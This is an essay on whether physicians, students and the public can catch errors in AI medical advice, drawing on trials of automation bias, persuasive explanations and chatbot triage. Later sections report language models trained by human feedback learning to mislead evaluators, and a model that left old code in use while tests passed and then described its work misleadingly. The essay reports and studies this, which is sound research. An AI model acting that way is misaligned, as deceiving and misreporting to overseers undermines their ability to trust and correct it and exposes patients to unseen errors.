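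The trial measured how much the physicians relied on the advice, not how well they could check it, because it scored their diagnoses and didn't ask them to say whether the model was right. A physician who never opened the recommendation could score well without catching an error. Another might have found the error quickly if told to look for one. The result is therefore a poor estimate of what a deliberate check can achieve. It is a better guide to what happens when busy doctors decide for themselves whether to check, which is how most people use these tools.

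A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that some of the physicians knew enough to do better. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in standard tests, and a green-to-red rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. The rating could show that a diagnosis was doubtful but not what the right one was, so the physicians had to work that out themselves.

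Doctors also miss errors when they edit a model's drafts. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 made-up patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it. If physicians had a 50% chance of catching each error, about one in 16 would catch all four, so the result fits a catch rate of roughly half or lower.

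### Before or after forming one's own view

Doctors might guard against a model's errors by forming their own opinion before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. In the trial, 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians.

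In one group, the physicians read the model's diagnoses and its suggestions for next steps before giving their own. In the other, they first wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed. They then pasted their answers and the case into the system, read the model's analysis and a comparison of it with their own, and revised or kept their answers.

The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%. The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

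This doesn't show that reading the model's answer first is a better way to catch errors. The model alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so physicians who relied on it more would tend to score higher. If the model had been worse than the physicians, relying on it would have lowered their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and they measured the quality of the final answers rather than how many of the model's mistakes the physicians caught. Among the physicians who answered first, seeing the model's analysis raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

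Physicians who formed their own view first spent about 11.5 minutes on each case, compared with 10.5 minutes for those who read the model's answer first. The difference could be due to chance.

The order of answering also affected the model. In 58 of the cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the model had. Although the model had instructions to ignore the physician's answer, its analysis still seems to have shifted towards it. If a doctor shows a model a mistaken diagnosis, the model may therefore repeat it and appear to agree. The obvious remedy is for the doctor to write down their own view and keep it from the model until it has answered, but the trial didn't test this.

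### Gaining overall while missing errors

Several trials have found that doctors do better with a model than without one. The Pakistani team behind the automation bias trial ran another with 58 physicians. It appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where three of the researchers work. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). The model alone did better still, although the physicians using it beat it in about a third of cases.

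In the automation bias trial, physicians who received wrong advice from the model in half the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for physicians in this trial who had no model. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different physicians and may have used different cases, but it raises the possibility that even advice with that many errors was better than none.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant improvement among physicians who had access to GPT-4, although the model alone scored higher than they did. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and credit their better result to the special instructions. Their physicians also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

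A gain in doctors' average score is weak evidence of how many of a model's errors they catch. A doctor who is right 70% of the time alone, and who copies a model that is right 90% of the time, gains 20 percentage points without catching any errors. If the doctor also caught and corrected half of the model's errors, without rejecting any of its correct answers, they would be right 95% of the time.

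The test of trainees and the automation bias trial both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are wrong less often, so fewer errors should get through even if doctors are no better at catching them. If a checker accepts 74% of wrong answers, about seven errors get through when a model is wrong ten times in 100 answers, but only one or two when it is wrong twice.

Planted errors are also an imperfect substitute for a model's own. A doctor who spots one bad recommendation out of six has good reason to distrust the other five, but in practice doctors may see dozens of sound answers between errors. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, in which case these studies would overstate how well doctors check.

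### Experienced specialists

Trainees and generalists may know too little to catch the errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

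| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

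*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 physicians at four levels of experience, up to consultant haematologists. Each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally with the model's reasoning. Only the less experienced physicians improved significantly. When the right disease wasn't on the list, physicians often failed to improve or did worse. With only seven physicians at each level, the study can't reliably show whether specialists were less misled by these lists.

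The best evidence on specialists comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors the researchers had planted.

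The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Chanda and colleagues argue that this isn't indiscriminate automation bias, because the physicians were selective. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 65% of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

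But the published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had copied its answer every time. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those before they saw its answer and in 31 afterwards.

As in the test of trainees, the researchers told the physicians not to use outside sources, so the physicians had only their own knowledge and the passages CORA had chosen. A specialist with a textbook might have done better. The sample of 48 decisions is also small, and the true share of right answers that physicians would keep could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. The physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they had judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

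## Whether the model's explanation helps or misleads the checker

Besides citing sources, as CORA did, most models explain their answers in their own words, and this could affect a checker in two ways.

The model's explanation could help by breaking the answer into steps that the checker can test. Suppose the model writes that the dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg because the patient is over 80 and has a creatinine of 1.8. A doctor who finds a creatinine of 1.3 in the records can see that the reason given for the lower dose is false.

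But an explanation could also make right and wrong answers alike more convincing. "Ten days balances the risk of a stroke against the time the stomach needs to heal" would sound just as sensible with 30 days in place of ten. A testable explanation raises d′, the measure of how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, but a merely persuasive one does not. If explanations made every answer half a standard deviation more convincing, the Chinese trainees described earlier would accept 94% of right answers instead of 86%, and 87% of wrong ones instead of 74%.

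A written explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, mention earlier findings that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision. The model might propose ten days because that figure is common in its training data, then cite the patient's kidneys as the reason. This hardly matters for the dose, which is right if the rule and the patient's figures are right. It matters more if the doctor takes the explanation as a sign that the model considered the kidneys. The doctor can test this by asking again in a new conversation with a normal kidney result and seeing whether the date changes.

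### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested how well 623 people without medical training could tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image-recognition program, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only the program's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

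| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the program was right | Change when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as giving the last two figures as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. Averaging them over ten right predictions and two wrong ones gives (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 7.7, which matches the paper's overall gain of 7.7 points.

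Most of the gain and most of the loss came from the prediction itself. Adding the written explanation increased each by about half, as one would expect if it mainly persuaded people. The extra loss was 4.8 points after adjustment, but that estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.3 to 9.3.

People with written explanations still did best on average, because the program was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate program, explanations would be better than a bare prediction as long as the program was right more than about 58% of the time. But the average counts missing a melanoma and mistaking a harmless mole for one equally, although missing a melanoma is more dangerous. Most of the improvement came from photographs of harmless moles.

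GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever the program had predicted. Xu and colleagues found that these explanations rarely described features that weren't there, though they often relied on ones that were unclear or only partly present. In one case, the program mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves had different shapes. That is a real warning sign, but some harmless moles have it too, so a layperson who carefully compared the explanation with the photograph might have become more confident in the wrong answer.

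Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because they give the reader less to disagree with. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious explanation might have misled fewer people.

### Family doctors on a harder task

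The study also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. The program's wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI attributes this to their expertise, but their accuracy also had little room to fall, because their first diagnosis without help was right only 11.5% of the time. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison, and they relied on the program more. So experience probably gives some protection, but the study doesn't show how much.

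The physicians improved most with the prediction alone, by about 26 points, compared with 18 for the written explanation. The difference could easily be due to chance. But the explanations seemed to give physicians a better idea of which of their answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could be useful in practice, since a doctor who knows which answers are doubtful can look them up.

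Physicians may be easier to sway if they see the model's view first. Among those given written explanations, the share who deferred completely to the program was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its prediction before making their own diagnosis. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups, so 19 points is about four people. Xu and colleagues also counted physicians as deferential if they were right only when the program was right. A physician who ignored the program and was right 11.5% of the time could easily be counted too, because they would miss two photographs in a row 78% of the time. The order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy, which is similar to what Everett and colleagues found.

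### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best. They scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher (uncertainty range 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

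Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

| What radiologists saw | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
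| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, but they were somewhat more willing to accept right ones. GPT-4 was also right in 16 cases instead of 15 when it reasoned step by step, and that one case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The reasoning made no significant difference in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured the reasoning.

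The list of five was much worse at protecting radiologists from errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. That would make omissions even harder to notice. The comparison is imperfect because the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, while the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four, and some of the seven errors may have been harder to spot.

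### Students with misleading explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet started their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct explanations from AI, and one saw explanations that the researchers had deliberately made plausible but wrong.

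*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that the students got 21% of the questions right without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. If each question had five options, guessing would give 20%, so these students had almost no knowledge to check an explanation against. Both kinds of explanation raised their average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

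In that group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation had promoted, so students chose that option about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. It is odd that students followed misleading explanations so readily yet gained only two points from correct ones. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to a particular option. The trial is good evidence that a persuasive wrong explanation can mislead beginners, but weaker evidence that a correct one doesn't help them.

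*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this trial with Xin and colleagues' year-long study of 372 senior students, who used AI on hospital placements while supervised by experienced doctors. Students who used AI more went on to report knowing more about it, and those who knew more reported thinking more critically. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision, or actively working through a case instead of reading a finished answer, could explain the difference. But students' ratings of their own critical thinking are poor evidence that they would catch more errors.

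### Why the results differ

The people in these studies differed greatly in what they could check an explanation against. If GPT-4's reasoning mentions a cyst with a thick wall, a radiologist can look for the wall on the scan and knows whether it matters. The laypeople could see that a mole was lopsided but didn't know how often harmless moles are lopsided too. The students had little besides the explanation itself. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence ...".

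Whenever GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the reasoning itself contained an error that a radiologist could find. But the explanations of the moles could be accurate in every detail and still support the wrong conclusion. Many of the misleading explanations that Teng and colleagues used also started from true premises.

Where explanations improved accuracy in the three studies, they seem to have done so largely by making people accept more right answers. That is useful if the model is usually right, but none of the studies shows that explanations made people reject more wrong answers, as a better check would.

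Other studies of explanations for medical images have also had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations meant to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning than with the prediction alone, and the benefit didn't depend on their experience. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also had a heat map to explain it. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

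### Satisfied physicians

The same review found that clinicians generally rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy. People can evidently like an explanation that does little to improve their accuracy, and the same may be true of whole answers.

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked physicians to rate answers to 25 real clinical dilemmas. The physicians first used GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, knowing what they were using, and later rated answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They gave similar scores in both stages. Their satisfaction didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers themselves were right, and with so few dilemmas they could have missed a weak relationship. But a high satisfaction score can't replace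 a test of accuracy.

### Selection by approval

Developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As Bowkis and colleagues argue, training for approval in this way mainly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Choosing between finished models by their ratings has a similar effect.

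Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, 15 obvious and five subtle. A doctor catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The table shows two ways training might change this.

| | Before training | Training removes obvious errors | Training also disguises some |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious errors | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 14.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
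| **Share caught** | **72.5%** | **32%** | **26%** |
| Errors missed | 5.5 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

In the middle column, as in the earlier example of obvious and subtle faults, fewer errors get past the doctor, but the doctor also catches a smaller share of all errors. A catch rate measured on the old model would therefore be far too high for the new one. The doctor also has to check about 53 answers to catch one error, up from seven, and may reasonably start to wonder whether checking is worth the effort.

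In the last column, training has removed nine of the obvious errors and turned another five into subtle ones. The model makes about half as many errors as before, but more errors reach patients. The effect of training on patients therefore depends on how many errors it removes and how many it only makes harder to spot.

### An early experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short computer program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the programs on their own tests.

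| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

After the models were trained, people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The models' arguments had become more consistent and their made-up evidence more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read, often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for first. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

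Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The training software cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it.

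Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions of the experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about ordinary training.

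Their criticism seems right, and the increases in the table are probably much larger than normal training would cause. But the flawed set-up resembles one real situation. A physician who rates the advice to restart a blood thinner after ten days can judge the argument for it but has no known correct date to compare it with, much as the reward model had no access to the story.

### Work that looks better than it is

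Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) described a similar problem in everyday use. Greenblatt thought AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, particularly when the work was hard to check. The systems often overstated what they had done and played down problems.

For example, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old functions. The model described its work as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said that it hadn't. A checker may learn more from asking specifically about what is missing than from reading the model's summary.

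This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Greenblatt also gave the models unusually long and difficult tasks, often without supervision, and expected people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see far fewer of these problems. It isn't always clear whether a model was hiding a failure or hadn't noticed it.

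*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where an AI company employee called it one of their favourite posts on the site. The employee objected to its "missing mood" but not to any of its particular claims, and Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like those in the post, but thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and a quick look by a person doesn't help much.

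## What a person without the expertise can check

Most patients know too little medicine to check a model's reasoning, and a fluent explanation can mislead them, as it misled the laypeople who judged photographs of moles. Patients can't check a doctor's reasoning either, so they usually decide whether to trust the doctor, and they might try to do the same with a model.

### Choosing between experts

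The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose our patient's cardiologist wants to restart the blood thinner after seven days and the gastroenterologist wants to wait 30. The patient can't judge the studies or learn to in time. Goldman suggests looking at five other things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

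Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, such as "The studies of early restarting are biased." Novices can judge exoteric statements. For example, a novice who has the test result can check "Your creatinine was 1.8." A novice can also watch the experts argue. If the cardiologist answers every point the gastroenterologist makes, and the gastroenterologist answers none in return, the cardiologist probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. A chatbot can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not the reply is sound.

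Magnus (2025) makes a similar point about style in *On trusting chatbots*. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the two together, but a language model can learn the style without the physics. Magnus also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only language, not the world. That is hard to reconcile with how often models have beaten physicians in the tests described earlier. Even so, a patient can't use style to tell wrong answers from right ones if both are written in the same style.

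A novice can reject some wrong answers by checking their exoteric statements, the ones that can be judged without expertise. Magnus asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in philosophy, and it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who doesn't know what the thesis is can still see that Popper and Lewis don't match the names in its title.

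### When agreement counts

A second opinion is worth having only if the second doctor might have disagreed. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that restarting after seven days is right, and that doctor X is three times as likely to recommend it if it is right as if it is wrong. X's recommendation then raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what doctor Y's agreement adds:

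odds after both agree = odds before × (chance X recommends it if right ÷ chance if wrong) × (chance Y agrees with X if right ÷ chance if wrong)

If Y is as reliable as X and judges independently, the last ratio is also 3, so the odds rise to 9:1, or a 90% chance. If Y always defers to X, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong.

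In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. For example, if well-informed doctors choose carefully whom to follow, and many of them follow one cardiologist, that is some evidence that the cardiologist is good.

A model's agreement with a doctor may not be independent either. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how models respond when someone endorses one of the possible answers. On medical questions, the endorser ranged from a medical student to a board-certified physician. The more senior the endorser, the more the models moved towards the endorsed answer, even when it was wrong, and the more confident they became in their errors. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as the others. A patient who types "My cardiologist says seven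 days. Is that right?" therefore learns less from a "yes" than one who asks whether seven days is right without mentioning the cardiologist.

### Credentials, interests and track records

A model's test scores are the nearest thing it has to credentials, and its scores on medical licensing exams are close to perfect. But doctors also have to treat patients under supervision before they can practise alone.

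Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs to show how interests can distort expert opinion. Only 5% of the analyses funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those with non-profit funding. A patient can often find out who paid for a study, but a chatbot's answer may draw on studies with either kind of funding without distinguishing them. The company that runs the chatbot also wants customers to come back, which may make the chatbot's answers more agreeable.

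Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an expert can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car running.

Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that this works better for repairs than for maintenance. If your new brake pads work well, the mechanic is good at fitting them, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. Restarting a blood thinner is more like maintenance, because a patient who stays well on it might have stayed well without it.

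Researchers can compile a much better track record for a model than for a doctor, because they can give the model thousands of test cases. But Magnus points out that the company may change the model at any time, and that the model's accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question. A patient who tests the chatbot on a subject they know may also be misled. ChatGPT could give Magnus a pretty good answer about a well-known argument in philosophy and then a terrible one about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis.

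Levy's broader objection is that using Goldman's criteria well takes expertise. For example, scientists have to rely on one another's work, and an outsider can't easily tell when they do so too much. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have, so a patient who trusts a hospital will trust the specialist it recommends. That helps only if the hospital deserves the trust. Levy grants that judging between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, because the judge can start from whatever the experts agree on. So the checking ratio may be below 1 even here, though a novice may still not know enough to do the check.

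### Buying work you couldn't do yourself

People often pay for expert work they couldn't do themselves, and it usually turns out well. Optimists about delegation, like Leike, think this is because judging work is often easier than doing it. For example, a government that couldn't develop a vaccine can pay for a trial to test whether one works.

Sceptics think people without expertise can buy good products mostly because the products are standard, so other experts have examined them and other customers have tried them. Work made to order is riskier. Suppose the owner of a plumbing firm pays a programmer for a customer database, and it turns out slow and full of bugs. An optimist would point out that the owner can see that without knowing how to code. But the owner couldn't tell beforehand which programmers were competent, and can't afford to commission five databases and keep the best.

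Medicine is a good example for the sceptics. Patients often feel better after taking a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, and for centuries they paid doctors to bleed them. They could see whether they recovered, but not whether they would have recovered without the treatment. When buyers can't judge work by its result, they depend on other people who can judge it.

Several institutions today do some of this judging for patients. A medical board decides who may practise and can take away a bad doctor's licence. A doctor whose negligence injures a patient may have to pay compensation. Pharmacists, nurses and other doctors see a doctor's prescriptions and notes, and may object to them.

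A patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot at home has much less protection. The chatbot has no medical licence to lose, and it is less clear when its maker would have to pay for harm caused by bad advice. Experts test models in studies such as NOHARM, but a patient can't learn from an error rate whether a particular answer is wrong. If the chatbot recommends apixaban, the patient still needs a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist will probably see the plan. But nobody has to approve a decision to stop taking apixaban, to buy ibuprofen, or to stay at home with a bad headache.

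### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested how well people make the last kind of decision. Its 1,298 participants, all in the UK, were each given one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

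The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, most often the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

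| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups chose the right course of action about equally often, 43% of the time overall, and tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Even so, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

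People using the models did worse than the models alone, partly because they asked poorly. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but only about 69% in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

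The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which together can mean bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Only the first participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the second participant how the headache started.

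The rest of the gap came from failures to judge the answer. Even if participants got every relevant condition they named from the model, they used the model's correct suggestions only about half the time. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Some may have named only one condition to finish quickly, but that wouldn't explain why they so often named the wrong one.

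A few participants did check what the model told them. One held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. When users leave out symptoms, a newer model could often prevent the problem by asking about them. If it also made fewer wrong suggestions, people would have fewer to reject, though they might be no better at recognizing them. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results for their users. Exam scores are a poor guide to those results, because in several cases a model got over 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users got under 20% on the matching scenario. Real patients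 might do better than these participants because they can feel where it hurts, or worse because they are frightened.

### Checking by search

The control group's results suggest that searching can work well when a trusted site has already explained the subject to the public. It works much less well on specialist questions. GPQA, a 2023 test, has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that its makers designed to be "Google-proof". Artificial Analysis reports that experts with PhDs got 65% right, while skilled non-experts got only 34%, even with web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

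Choosing among four proposed answers is similar to checking them, so the 34% suggests that searching may be an unreliable way to check a specialist answer. Most medical questions are easier to look up than these, but the restart date isn't, because respectable sources disagree about it and the patient has no way to choose between them.

Models have since outscored the specialists on this test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1, released in September 2024, was the first model to beat experts with PhDs on GPQA's hardest questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of about 95% in September 2026. The firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the maximum.

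A non-expert who searches for their own answer and rejects the model's whenever the two differ would now do more harm than good. Suppose the person is right 34% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the person wrong on 0.95 × 0.66 ≈ 63% of questions, while the reverse happens on 0.05 × 0.34 ≈ 1.7%. The person would therefore reject a right answer about 37 times as often as they replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

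### Checks a patient can make

Our patient can't work out whether ten days is the right time to restart the blood thinner. But they know some things about themselves that their doctor may not, and can reject an answer that gets these wrong.

Before asking the model, patients should write down every medicine they take, including over-the-counter ones such as ibuprofen, along with their weight, latest kidney result and any earlier bleeds. They can give the model the whole list and check whether the answer mentions each item. If it doesn't mention clopidogrel, for example, they can ask how that drug affects the answer. This could catch an omission that a doctor with an incomplete medication list would miss, but not one that takes medical knowledge to notice, such as a missing plan to find the source of the bleeding.

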